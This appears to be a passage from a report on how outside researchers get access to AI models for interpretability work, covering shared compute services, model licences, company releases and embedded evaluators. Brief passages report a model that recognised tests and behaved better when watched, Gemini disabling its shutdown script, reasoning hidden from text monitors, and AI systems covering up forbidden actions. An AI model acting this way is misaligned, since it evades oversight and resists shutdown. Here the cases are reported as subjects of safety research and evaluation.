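NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40 GPUs each. The machines are part of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Each A40 has 48 GB of memory, so a machine with four of them can hold a model with 70 billion weights.

NDIF marks Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 (671 billion weights) as "warm". This probably means it keeps the smaller two loaded and loads the larger two on request. The H200 machine couldn't hold both larger models at once, because they would need 1,481 GB even with R1 compressed to one byte per weight, and the machine has 1,128 GB.

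NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, EleutherAI's GPT-J and the image generator FLUX.1. Users can ask NDIF to load other models, including checkpoints from earlier in training, so the service could help with the studies of how models learn that Pythia and Olmo make possible. In October 2025 NDIF opened Workbench, a website for running some of these experiments without writing code.

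NDIF doesn't seem to publish a count of active users. It mentions more than 110 published papers, 1,200 members in its chat group and 100 universities and labs. The paper count covers both NDIF and nnsight, and many people use nnsight only on their own machines, so we can't tell how many studies relied on the shared service.

NSF announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University to build NDIF, more than twice the total of all the grants in the previous section's table. The award runs from May 2024 to April 2028, and NSF is committing the money in stages. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models* shows that NSF had committed $6,191,643 of award 2408455 by August 2025, up from $1,609,400 at the start.

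The $9 million grant also has to cover software and a national training programme, while NSF supports the Illinois supercomputers separately. Renting the eight H200s alone would cost about $323,000 a year at the median price. NDIF therefore probably costs the public well over $9 million in total.

### The European version

A group in Germany has tried to build a similar service for Europe. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in May and June 2025. The group installed NDIF's software on a server with eight 48 GB GPUs and chose 16 researchers from 29 applicants.

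Three models filled all eight of the server's GPUs. GPT-2 Small took one GPU, an 8-billion-weight version of DeepSeek R1 took two, and a 70-billion-weight version took five. The software couldn't put two models on the same GPU, so GPT-2 Small took up a 48 GB GPU with about half a gigabyte of weights. At two bytes per weight for the larger models, the weights of all three needed about 158 GB of the server's 384 GB of GPU memory.

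The researchers used the service more as the pilot went on, with over 700 requests on the busiest day. Most requests succeeded, but models sometimes froze, and some crashed when spread over several GPUs. Downloading activations took up to 30 minutes. Slow downloads are a weakness of any remote service when a researcher wants the activations themselves and not just a result calculated from them. Researchers also couldn't train dictionaries on the service.

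About half the participants who gave feedback thought eDIF had saved them 10–30% of their time, a third said 30–50%, and one person said more. These proportions could come from just six people, and Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few users responded. The request log is better evidence that people found the service useful.

The group also tried to run eDIF on a university supercomputer in Erlangen, which had eight AMD GPUs with 192 GB of memory each. Switching from Nvidia to AMD took only small adjustments, but the supercomputer's rules were a bigger obstacle. Each user gets a machine for a limited time, whereas a shared service has to stay on, and the security rules didn't allow the packaging software that NDIF relies on. The group had to rewrite much of the setup and didn't attempt a full version.

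Grant conditions can cause similar trouble. In June 2026 the Erlangen computing centre, NHR@FAU (2026), said it had cut back a service that gave researchers ordinary chat and text generation with language models because of the terms of its grants. The centre owns many GPUs, but grants paid for nearly all of them, and the terms don't allow it to reserve machines permanently for such a service. The same terms would presumably also rule out a permanent eDIF.

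### Other sources of free computing

NDIF also receives computing through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which combines contributions from US agencies and companies. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that the programme has supported more than 600 research teams since 2024. Demand is far greater than that number suggests. *One Year In*, by OpenMined, a contributor to NAIRR, reports requests for nearly 100 million GPU-hours in the first year, enough to keep about 11,400 GPUs running all year.

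Other tools and models in this report also used donated or public machines:

| Source of computing | Who provides it | What it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Delta and DeltaAI | NSF and the University of Illinois | NDIF |
| NAIRR | US agencies and companies | NDIF |
| Erlangen supercomputer | NHR@FAU | Tests of eDIF |
| Isambard | British government | Speed tests of vLLM-Lens |
| Vector Institute | Ontario, Canada and company sponsors | CLT-Forge |
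| TPU Research Cloud | Google | EleutherAI's GPT-J |
| CoreWeave | The company | EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B |
| Stability AI | The company | EleutherAI's Pythia |

In these cases, public computers mostly supported tools, while companies' donations mostly went to training EleutherAI's models. Training needs a lot of computing once, which a sponsor can give as a single donation, but a service like NDIF needs machines for as long as people use it.

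### What a university group still can't do

A university can afford to read activations from a trillion-weight model. The lie-detection probes that vLLM-Lens's developers ran on Kimi-K2.5 would cost less than $5 at the median H100 price. The difficulty is getting 16 connected H100s, even briefly.

A group could even repeat Goodfire's run on a small scale. Delta has eight machines with eight H200s each, according to NCSA, which runs it. ACCESS, which allocates time on US academic supercomputers, lists a limit of one of these machines and 48 hours per job, with an average wait of 4.8 hours. At Goodfire's speed, the 59.5 hours of work would fit into two jobs. The group would still need a large enough allocation, 33 terabytes of storage and someone who understands inference servers.

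To use circuit-tracer on Kimi K2, the group would need a full set of dictionaries, one for each of the model's 61 layers. Storing activations for all the layers would take about 2,000 terabytes. The group could save space by collecting one layer at a time and deleting the data after training each dictionary, but it would then have to run the model 61 times. Those runs would cost around $134,000, not counting training, which is about the size of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 grant to Decode Research.

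Retraining all the weights of a trillion-weight model is further out of reach, because at 16 bytes per weight it needs about 16,000 GB of GPU memory. That would take 15 machines with eight H200s each, and Delta has only eight such machines. A researcher can still add a hidden behaviour and test whether her tools find it, using methods that need less memory because they keep the original weights unchanged and train a small number of extra ones. But she couldn't repeat the company's own post-training with different data, as researchers have done with the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2, even if the company published everything she needed.

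## Licences, and what companies release or keep back

A researcher with enough GPUs still needs permission to use a model and to publish what she makes from it. A company that calls its model "open" may have granted only some of five separate permissions: to download the weights, inspect them, modify them, redistribute them, and publish things derived from them, such as a dictionary. Someone who pays for a chatbot can use the model but has none of these permissions.

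### What the licences allow

All the licences in this table let people inspect, modify and redistribute what they cover. They differ in their limits and conditions.

| Licence | Examples | Limits on use | Conditions for passing on copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | TransformerLens, nnsight, vLLM-Lens, Neuronpedia's code | None | Keep the copyright notice and licence text |
| Apache 2.0 | Gemma 4, gpt-oss, Qwen3 | None | Include the licence, keep existing notices, mark changed files |
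| Gemma Terms of Use | Gemma 1, 2 and 3 | Google's list of prohibited uses | Include the terms, bind recipients to the use restrictions, add a notice, mark changed files |
| Llama community licence | Llama 3.1, 3.3 and 4 | Meta's list of prohibited uses; the largest companies need separate permission | Include the licence, display "Built with Llama" |

Google released the first three generations of Gemma under its own licence terms and the fourth under Apache 2.0. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) says the company chose Apache because developers already understand what it lets them modify and reuse.

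Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which still cover the older models, let Google end the agreement with anyone who breaches it. That person must then delete every copy of Gemma and everything derived from it. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", though it's hard to see how it could do this to weights on somebody's own computer. Apache 2.0, which covers the newer models, has no list of prohibited uses, and its copyright permission is irrevocable.

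Bans on certain uses can be especially awkward for safety research. Google's list has included attempts to get around a model's safety filters. Read literally, that could cover a researcher who suppresses a model's refusals to find out how they work, although Google seems unlikely to object to a published study. The older terms also count running Gemma on a website as distribution, so a service like Neuronpedia has to pass the restrictions on to its visitors.

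### Gated downloads

Some makers restrict, or "gate", downloads of their models. TransformerLens lists Llama, Mistral and Gemma as gated families, which users can load only with a Hugging Face access token. To get access, users create an account, accept the maker's terms and share their contact details. Meta also asks Llama users for their legal name, date of birth and employer, then decides whether to approve the request.

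The access form delays most people only briefly, and it is easy to avoid because the licences allow redistribution. Unsloth, a company that makes software for fine-tuning models, hosts a copy of Llama 3.3 70B without a form. Anyone who downloads that copy still has to follow Meta's licence, but Meta doesn't learn who they are.

Meta's geographic restriction is harder to avoid. Meta does not license the multimodal models in Llama 3.2 and Llama 4, which accept images as well as text, to people living in the European Union or companies based there. Every Llama 4 model is multimodal. A group in Darmstadt or Amsterdam can therefore study Llama 3.3, which accepts only text, but has no licence to download Llama 4 and study its internals.

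### Publishing a dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B and wants to put it online. Meta's *LLAMA 3.3 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* lets her use, copy and modify the model and create derivative works, so she can clearly record activations, train on them and publish a paper about the results.

She has to include a copy of the agreement and prominently display "Built with Llama" if she distributes Llama, a derivative work of it, or a product or service that contains either. It's unclear whether a dictionary is any of these. Llama 3.3's residual stream has 8,192 numbers, so a dictionary with 65,536 features has about 1.1 billion weights, and none of them is copied from Meta. Whether training on a model's activations creates a derivative work is unsettled in copyright law.

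Meta narrowed this condition in Llama 3.1. The Llama 3 clause applied to any product or service that "uses" the model, and version 3.1 changed the word to "contains", according to *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024). A dictionary is of little use without Llama but doesn't contain it, so she has a better argument under the newer wording that the condition doesn't apply.

Another condition is more relevant to her case. Since version 3.1, anyone who distributes an AI model created or trained using Llama or its outputs must begin the model's name with "Llama". An SAE trained with Llama could well count, since it is a small neural network. Goodfire's SAE for the same model meets the condition, as it is called Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50.

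To be cautious, she would act as if all the terms apply. She would start the dictionary's name with "Llama", put "Built with Llama" on its page, and include Meta's agreement, its copyright notice and a link to its list of prohibited uses. This takes a few minutes, but accepting the terms means she shouldn't promise users that they can do anything they like with the dictionary. She can ignore the clause about companies with more than 700 million monthly users, the threshold given in ConductAtlas' *llama community license agreement*, but a company of that size might need Meta's permission before using her work with Llama. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* keeps the same redistribution clause, so the answer would be much the same for a newer model.

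The licensing question is simpler for a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Its two halves start as full copies of the model under study, so an NLA for Llama is clearly a modified Llama, and every condition of the Llama licence applies.

Whether Gemma 3's terms cover an SAE depends on what Google calls "Model Derivatives". These include any model made by transferring patterns from Gemma so that the new model performs similarly, and Google mentions methods that use "intermediate data representations". Activations are intermediate data representations, but an SAE isn't meant to perform like Gemma, so it probably falls outside this part of the definition. It might still be a "work based on Gemma", a phrase Google doesn't define. Transcoders are closer to meeting the similar-performance condition, because each one is trained to imitate part of the model.

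Google released the first Gemma Scope under a Creative Commons licence that requires only attribution, but kept Gemma 2 itself under stricter terms. This isn't much of a guide for other developers, because Google owns both and could choose whatever licence it liked.

### Have licences stopped any projects?

Llama Scope, Goodfire's SAEs and the NLAs for Gemma 3 are all published work on models with these conditions, so the terms have evidently allowed the main kinds of dictionary. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers who choose a different model after reading a licence have nothing to publish about that choice. Any effect would appear as a gradual shift from Llama to Qwen or Gemma 4, which would be hard to attribute to licences because people have many other reasons to prefer a newer model.

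Copyright has led to a documented loss of training data. In 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, got the website that hosted the Pile dataset to take down Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books in the Pile. EleutherAI had trained its Pythia models on the Pile so that researchers could trace a model's behaviour to its training text. Anyone without a saved copy could no longer get some of that text from the official source, even though the licence on Pythia's weights hadn't changed.

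### Dictionaries that companies kept

Companies have also described SAEs that nobody outside can use because they weren't released. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic reported SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. They published pages showing what many of the features respond to, but not the SAEs. For one day, Anthropic also let the public talk to a version of Claude with its feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up, which made it mention the bridge in nearly every answer. OpenAI published a viewer for its 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4, but not the SAE's weights.

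Anthropic's newer tools follow the same pattern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for three Claude models but released NLA pairs only for open models. The company could hardly have released the Claude pairs, because they are lightly altered copies of Claude and publishing them would amount to publishing Claude.

That reason doesn't apply to an SAE, which contains no part of the model. But an SAE for a closed model is not much use by itself, because its encoder needs activations as input and outsiders can't get any from Claude or GPT-4. A researcher could study the decoder, for example to see which features point in similar directions, but couldn't test whether a feature does what its label suggests.

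Publishing a dictionary of a model's features would reveal how wide the model is, because each feature direction has as many numbers as the activation it describes. OpenAI has refused to disclose this kind of detail. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites competition and safety as the reasons for withholding the model's size and design, though it doesn't discuss dictionaries.

A less charitable explanation is that companies want to keep the commercial value for themselves. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that businesses don't use AI in many financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour, and that interpretability could help. If he is right, good dictionaries for Claude are a business asset. Keeping them private also means that Anthropic's staff choose which features the public sees. None of this shows bad faith, but outsiders have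 to take claims about Claude's features largely on trust, whereas they can check claims about Gemma's features themselves.

### Why companies release anything

A company that publishes weights or dictionaries benefits because outsiders study its models for free. They find faults, write software that supports the models and train people to use them. Publishing can also help with recruitment, since someone who has spent a year working on a company's models with its methods needs little training to join it. As we saw, over a third of Anthropic's past fellows became full-time employees.

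Companies also release open models to strengthen their market position. Google says the Apache licence makes Gemma 4 more widely applicable and useful, so more developers will presumably choose it over a rival's model. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released two open-weight models called Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. It also sells Tinker, a service for customising open models, so it earns money when people want models they can alter.

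Safety is the reason companies give most readily, and it can support either releasing work or keeping it back. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues that every model carries the assumptions of the people who trained it, and that open weights let others inspect and revise those assumptions. It says that without strong open models, knowledge of how to train and run AI could end up in a few labs, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern the technology.

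But Thinking Machines also accepts that anyone can misuse public weights and a release is irreversible. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic said had found thousands of unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser. Such a model could help defenders fix the flaws or help attackers exploit them before the fixes arrive. Thinking Machines therefore rejects releasing weights indiscriminately and proposes widening access in stages. The company might begin with a monitored programming interface, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders, then publish the weights once the evidence supports it. A model that is too risky today might become safe to release after people patch more of their systems.

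Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines ran its own tests, brought in four outside organisations and fine-tuned the model to bring out its most harmful abilities. It concluded that the weights were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Comparison with existing models is a sensible test for a model behind the frontier, but a weaker safeguard if every company uses it. Each release can raise the level of risk against which the next is judged, so a series of releases could all pass and still add up to a large increase in risk. Thinking Machines partly recognises this when it says that staying behind the most dangerous models is not enough by itself.

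Under this plan, a programming interface and hosted fine-tuning wouldn't normally give interpretability researchers a model's activations, so they would have to wait for the final stage, which might never come for the most capable models. A service like NDIF could give them earlier access by running approved experiments without handing over the weights. The company's proposal doesn't describe such a stage but would allow one, since the options it lists are only examples.

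The plan also relies on making models safer before release in ways that may not last. Thinking Machines hopes to reduce dangerous knowledge through the choice of training data or through later training, and calls this an open research question. The evidence on later training is discouraging. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked inside public models that researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity facts. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so someone with the weights might be able to recover it. Discovering this required open weights, which is a fair argument for releasing them, at least for models that can't do much harm.

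People disagree about how much risk open weights add overall. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics should compare open weights with what people could already do using closed models or a web search, and that existing research was insufficient to determine the added risk. That is still the right comparison, but the paper was written before models could find security flaws on the scale reported for Mythos, so the result may well be different now.

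### The charge that "open" AI helps the largest companies

Some critics think the debate about misuse overlooks a more basic problem, the concentration of power in a few companies. In *Open (For Business)*, Widder, West and Whittaker (2023) argue that companies use the word "open" loosely, often as marketing, and that even a truly open model does little to spread power, because few organisations can afford the computing power, data and labour needed to train and run a large one. Google and Meta also built the main programming frameworks, TensorFlow and PyTorch, so they can influence how everyone else works and more easily bring outside improvements into their own products. Companies can then cite their openness when they ask governments for lighter regulation.

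Companies and independent researchers have often relied on each other to build and use interpretability tools. EleutherAI could train Pythia only because a company supplied the computing power, and most public libraries are built on PyTorch, which was originally developed at Meta. Volunteers have trained dictionaries for Gemma and Qwen that make those models more useful to study, at no cost to Google or Alibaba. A nonprofit also asked charitable donors to help pay for displaying the first Gemma Scope, a Google release.

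The usual reply is that openness can be worth having even if it doesn't equalise power. Even Widder, West and Whittaker accept that it can allow some transparency and reuse. Kapoor and colleagues go further, arguing that open weights let more people decide how a model should behave and allow research that isn't possible through a programming interface. Their reply is convincing for interpretability, because a researcher who patches activations can do her work without competing with Google. She needs a model she can examine, and a university can provide most of the rest. The critique is much stronger about which models exist, because a licence to use Gemma 4, however permissive, gives her no say in how Google trains Gemma 5.

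### Two labs change their priorities

Even a company that keeps releasing models may lose interest in building tools to study them. The two company teams that have supplied most of the ideas and dictionaries have both said they are moving away from trying to explain models completely.

Google DeepMind's team announced its change on 1 December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say that they have stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks, to work instead on problems that matter for safety now, and that they have made SAE research a lower priority. They had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs on the standard measures of how accurately an SAE copies an activation and how few features it uses. Looking back, they felt they had learned little from this, because nobody knew what level of error would be good enough.

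They learned more once they applied SAEs to practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few SAE features would perform better than an ordinary one on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given just after the announcement, Nanda concludes that SAEs help researchers find the unexpected but work less well than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want.

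The team's main example of what it wants to do instead comes from Anthropic. In pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts describing a test and prompts describing a real user, and subtracted that from the model's activations as it ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%. According to Nanda and colleagues, SAEs did no better at this than the simple subtraction, despite the effort researchers had put into them.

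In another case, the team wanted to know why Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The team first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that Gemini was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the prompt made clear that shutting down took priority, Gemini always complied, so the team didn't need a tool for reading activations.

Some readers disliked the new approach. One commented that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that researchers who ask how each project will be useful within ten years would have told Newton to work on something else. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Nanda and colleagues concede that curiosity-driven research might produce more of the rare big discoveries, and say that their own team disagrees about how much of it to do. They think the field already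 has plenty of it because researchers enjoy it. They may be right about the balance, but if every large team reasons this way, expensive curiosity-driven work that needs a company's computers will be the first to stop.

A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described the Anthropic team's own shift. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards less detailed descriptions of how models think.

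One good reason to study models' internals is that models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so monitors that read only a model's text may miss more. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. But the models in question are Anthropic's own, and a monitor built for Claude doesn't automatically give outsiders anything to use on Qwen.

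| Team | What it is doing less of | What it is doing more of |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Complete reverse-engineering; basic research on SAEs | Specific safety problems, with the simplest method that works |
| Anthropic | Breaking models fully into components | Monitoring, investigating misbehaviour, broader descriptions of model thinking |

### Effects on public tools

So far there is little sign that either change has reduced the supply of tools. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, its largest set of dictionaries, in the same month as its announcement. But a project of that size must have started much earlier, so it reflects the team's old priorities.

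Gemma 4 will be a better test. By mid-October 2026, about six and a half months after its release, Neuronpedia listed no dictionaries for it from Google. It is too early to blame the new priorities, since Google took about nine months to release dictionaries for Gemma 3. If none has appeared for Gemma 4 by the spring of 2027, the new priorities will be a much more likely explanation. Nanda and colleagues say they still welcome work on infrastructure and datasets when it removes an obstacle to useful research, which allows for more releases but doesn't commit Google to any.

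Nanda and colleagues now hold projects on very small models such as GPT-2 Small to a higher standard, because the findings may not apply to modern ones. They recommend trying prompts, probes and steering before anything more elaborate, and point out that simple methods need less computing power, which suits researchers outside the big companies. Outside researchers who follow this advice will need fewer dictionaries but better access to large models, which makes a library like vLLM-Lens more valuable.

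Anthropic's update is only two days old, but Lindsey dates the change to the past year, and Anthropic's team and fellows released tools throughout that time, including the NLAs and the Jacobian Lens. Work on SAEs has also continued, at least among the fellows. The June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a fellows' project on a new kind of SAE that averages over whole turns of a conversation. In the October edition, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented an improved Jacobian Lens. It sorts a layer's activations into clusters, calculates a matrix for each, and combines the matrices in a way that mostly discards the clusters with poor results. They released the code and ready-made lenses, with a demonstration on a Qwen model.

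The kind of tool has changed. Anthropic's recent releases for open models are mostly ways to turn activations into words, often on one layer or with a small matrix for each layer, and none is a large dictionary suite like Gemma Scope 2. Some research now uses no trained dictionaries. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, used the neurons that a model already has. In open-weight models, suitable neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples, and they steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. If this holds for more models, an outsider with the weights could do much of this work on the day a model comes out, without waiting for its maker or a volunteer to train a dictionary. Tracing a calculation through every layer would still be difficult, and both companies say they are now doing less of that work.

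## Do company releases decide what outsiders can examine?

Outside researchers can write their own software, train their own dictionaries and rent their own GPUs. For the model itself, they nearly always need a company to have released the weights. The argument that companies therefore decide what outsiders can examine has four premises:

1. To study a model's internals, a researcher needs its weights or a service that runs experiments on them.
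2. Outsiders rarely get such a service for a closed model.
3. Outsiders can't train models of comparable ability themselves.
4. Companies make nearly all the capable models whose weights are public.

If all four are true, company releases determine which capable models outsiders can study from the inside. This could be true of companies as a group even if no single company has much control. It would still leave open which questions outsiders ask about those models.

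### What researchers do with and without the weights

Researchers can't patch a model's activations without access to them, so almost by definition they need either the model's weights or a service that provides that access. How much this need affects research is less obvious. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) tried to find out by reading several hundred papers for *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University.

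They picked eight families of open models, mainly by popularity and test scores. They then searched a database of over 260 million scholarly articles for papers that named one of the families in the title or abstract, and reviewed up to 100 of the most cited for each family. Of the 557 papers, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights. A few papers are counted more than once because they used several families. About 67% of the 258 fine-tuned a model, and 27%, or roughly 70, examined a model's weights, activations or other internals.

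Miller and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned GPT-4 or Claude 3. In 129 of them, the researchers had used the models, always by prompting, which means sending inputs and studying the outputs. A separate search found eight papers in which researchers had fine-tuned GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's programming interface. Those researchers couldn't see what changed inside the model, because the interface reports only prediction errors and accuracy during training.

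Miller and colleagues' 27% figure excludes papers that only prompted an open model, so the share of all open-model research that looks inside must be lower. The study also covered only published work up to 2024, so it misses anything companies did privately with their own closed models. Half of the papers that needed weights had an author at a company, often working with a university, so company researchers benefit from open releases too.

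Researchers can still learn a lot from prompting. In one paper that the CSET team describes, researchers asked models how confident they were in their answers and found that the models tended to be overconfident. This method did not perform significantly worse than methods that read a model's internals. Another group got causal evidence about training without seeing the model's activations. After they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of harmful examples, it became less likely to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on a harmless dataset of over 50,000 examples also weakened its refusals.

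Someone who sees only a model's outputs can often show that a fault exists, how common it is and what triggers it. They may even find the cause, as Google DeepMind's team did when it reworded a prompt and Gemini stopped disabling its shutdown script. Evidence from outputs is weakest when a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better because of it. Researchers detected this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by changing its activations, which an ordinary account does not allow.

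Users of a closed model also depend on the company to keep it available and unchanged. Researchers who tested ChatGPT's mathematical ability through the website couldn't tell exactly which version they were using. Once a company withdraws a version, outsiders can't repeat experiments on it. During the CSET study, OpenAI cut users' upload limit for fine-tuning data from 1 gigabyte to 512 megabytes.

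### A service for closed models

Structured access could in principle give outsiders most of what they need without a release. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) proposed extending NDIF, the shared service that runs researchers' experiments on large open models, to closed ones. He wanted a compromise between closed models, whose internals outsiders can't examine, and open models, which a company can't recall once people misuse them. His example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people have used to make sexual images of children. Its maker, Stability AI, has no practical way to stop this because so many copies exist.

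Under the proposal, a researcher would write an experiment as she does for NDIF now, and a neutral organisation would run it on the closed model. The NSF-funded service would be the first neutral host. The most obvious danger is that a user might copy the weights. Besides forbidding this by contract, Bau suggests limiting how much data can leave the service. If the weights take up $S$ gigabytes and all users together can download $B$ gigabytes a day, copying the whole model would take at least

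$$T = \frac{S}{B}$$

days. A trillion-weight model at two bytes per weight takes up 2,000 gigabytes. With a limit of 5 gigabytes a day, a thief who used everyone's allowance would need 400 days, and the host would have plenty of time to notice.

That limit would hardly affect the John and Mary experiment. Each run returns two logits, so about two hundred runs produce less than two kilobytes. But Goodfire collected 33 terabytes of activations to train one dictionary for Kimi K2. Downloading that much data at 5 gigabytes a day would take 18 years, so the host would have to let researchers train dictionaries on its machines, as well as run short experiments.

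A download limit also does less to prevent imitation. Miller and colleagues describe white-box distillation, in which developers use a large model's internal values to train a smaller one. An imitator doesn't need every weight, so she might get something valuable long before the 400 days were up. The model outline that nnsight loads would also reveal the model's design, which some companies keep secret. A host could hide the outline behind a few standard access points, as Garcon did for Anthropic's staff, but then researchers could study only what those points exposed.

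None of these problems looks impossible to solve, at least for short experiments. The bigger obstacle is that companies have little reason to take part. Miller and colleagues note that concerns about intellectual property, competition and revenue encourage companies to limit access. All the models on NDIF's public list still have public weights. If a company did join, researchers would presumably choose their own questions, as NDIF's users do today. Bau's memo leaves open whether the company could review their papers before publication.

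### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have been more willing to give access to a few outsiders they choose. For example, the UK AI Security Institute sets its own research questions but relied on OpenAI's cooperation to test GPT-5.6 Sol.

Private evaluators used to get access mostly to finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive or work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A company may use a model internally long before the public can, and a misaligned model could do damage during that time, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Apollo also thinks the risk depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model.

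In October 2026 Anthropic began giving what it calls employee-like access to staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment and some of its internal tools. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people.

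Three weeks later METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and to say whether its findings depended on it. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists but can't check it, which is better than not knowing but much worse than having a model to experiment on.

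A company's check of outside work before publication needn't change much. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety testing for gpt-oss, OpenAI's check led METR to make one material edit, removing a reference to an early draft of an OpenAI paper. METR's conclusions stayed the same.

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a larger set of arrangements with METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models. Depending on the project, the four organisations may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible.

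Goodfire's project is the closest to the research that public interpretability tools support. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the project, in which Goodfire's interpretability researchers will work inside OpenAI and use Goodfire's own platform to analyse model internals. Their main aims are to monitor and debug training runs and to improve alignment. OpenAI says its own researchers are the primary audience, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

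This white-box access to a closed frontier model is a clear exception to the claim that outsiders don't get it, but how far Goodfire counts as an outsider is debatable. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, and Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had already invested in it. Goodfire may well do excellent work, but it has commercial reasons to keep both companies happy.

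When Goodfire studied how Olmo's training data produced unwanted behaviour, it chose the question itself and needed nobody's approval to publish. Ai2 had released the data and training recipe, so anyone who doubted the results could repeat the work. Goodfire's researchers may learn more about frontier models at OpenAI, but other people will have a harder time checking their findings.

Published accounts of OpenAI's other three projects describe access to chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), training records and checkpoints, but don't mention recording or changing activations. METR has the most freedom over its questions. OpenAI chose which training run METR would study, its largest reinforcement learning run to date, but METR can set its own priorities within it and decide what to search for. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes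 a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the safeguards on themselves or their successors.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan for Transluce staff to spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to at least one model that is available only inside the company. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI pays for the computing. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI hasn't released.

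| Assessor and host | What the work is about | What the assessor can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Its conclusions; Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs, using model internals | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four agreed claims about whether models subvert safeguards | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
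| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A report on released models only; OpenAI can request redactions |

OpenAI can't ask Apollo for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, a useful protection that the table leaves out. Apollo can also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. But it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

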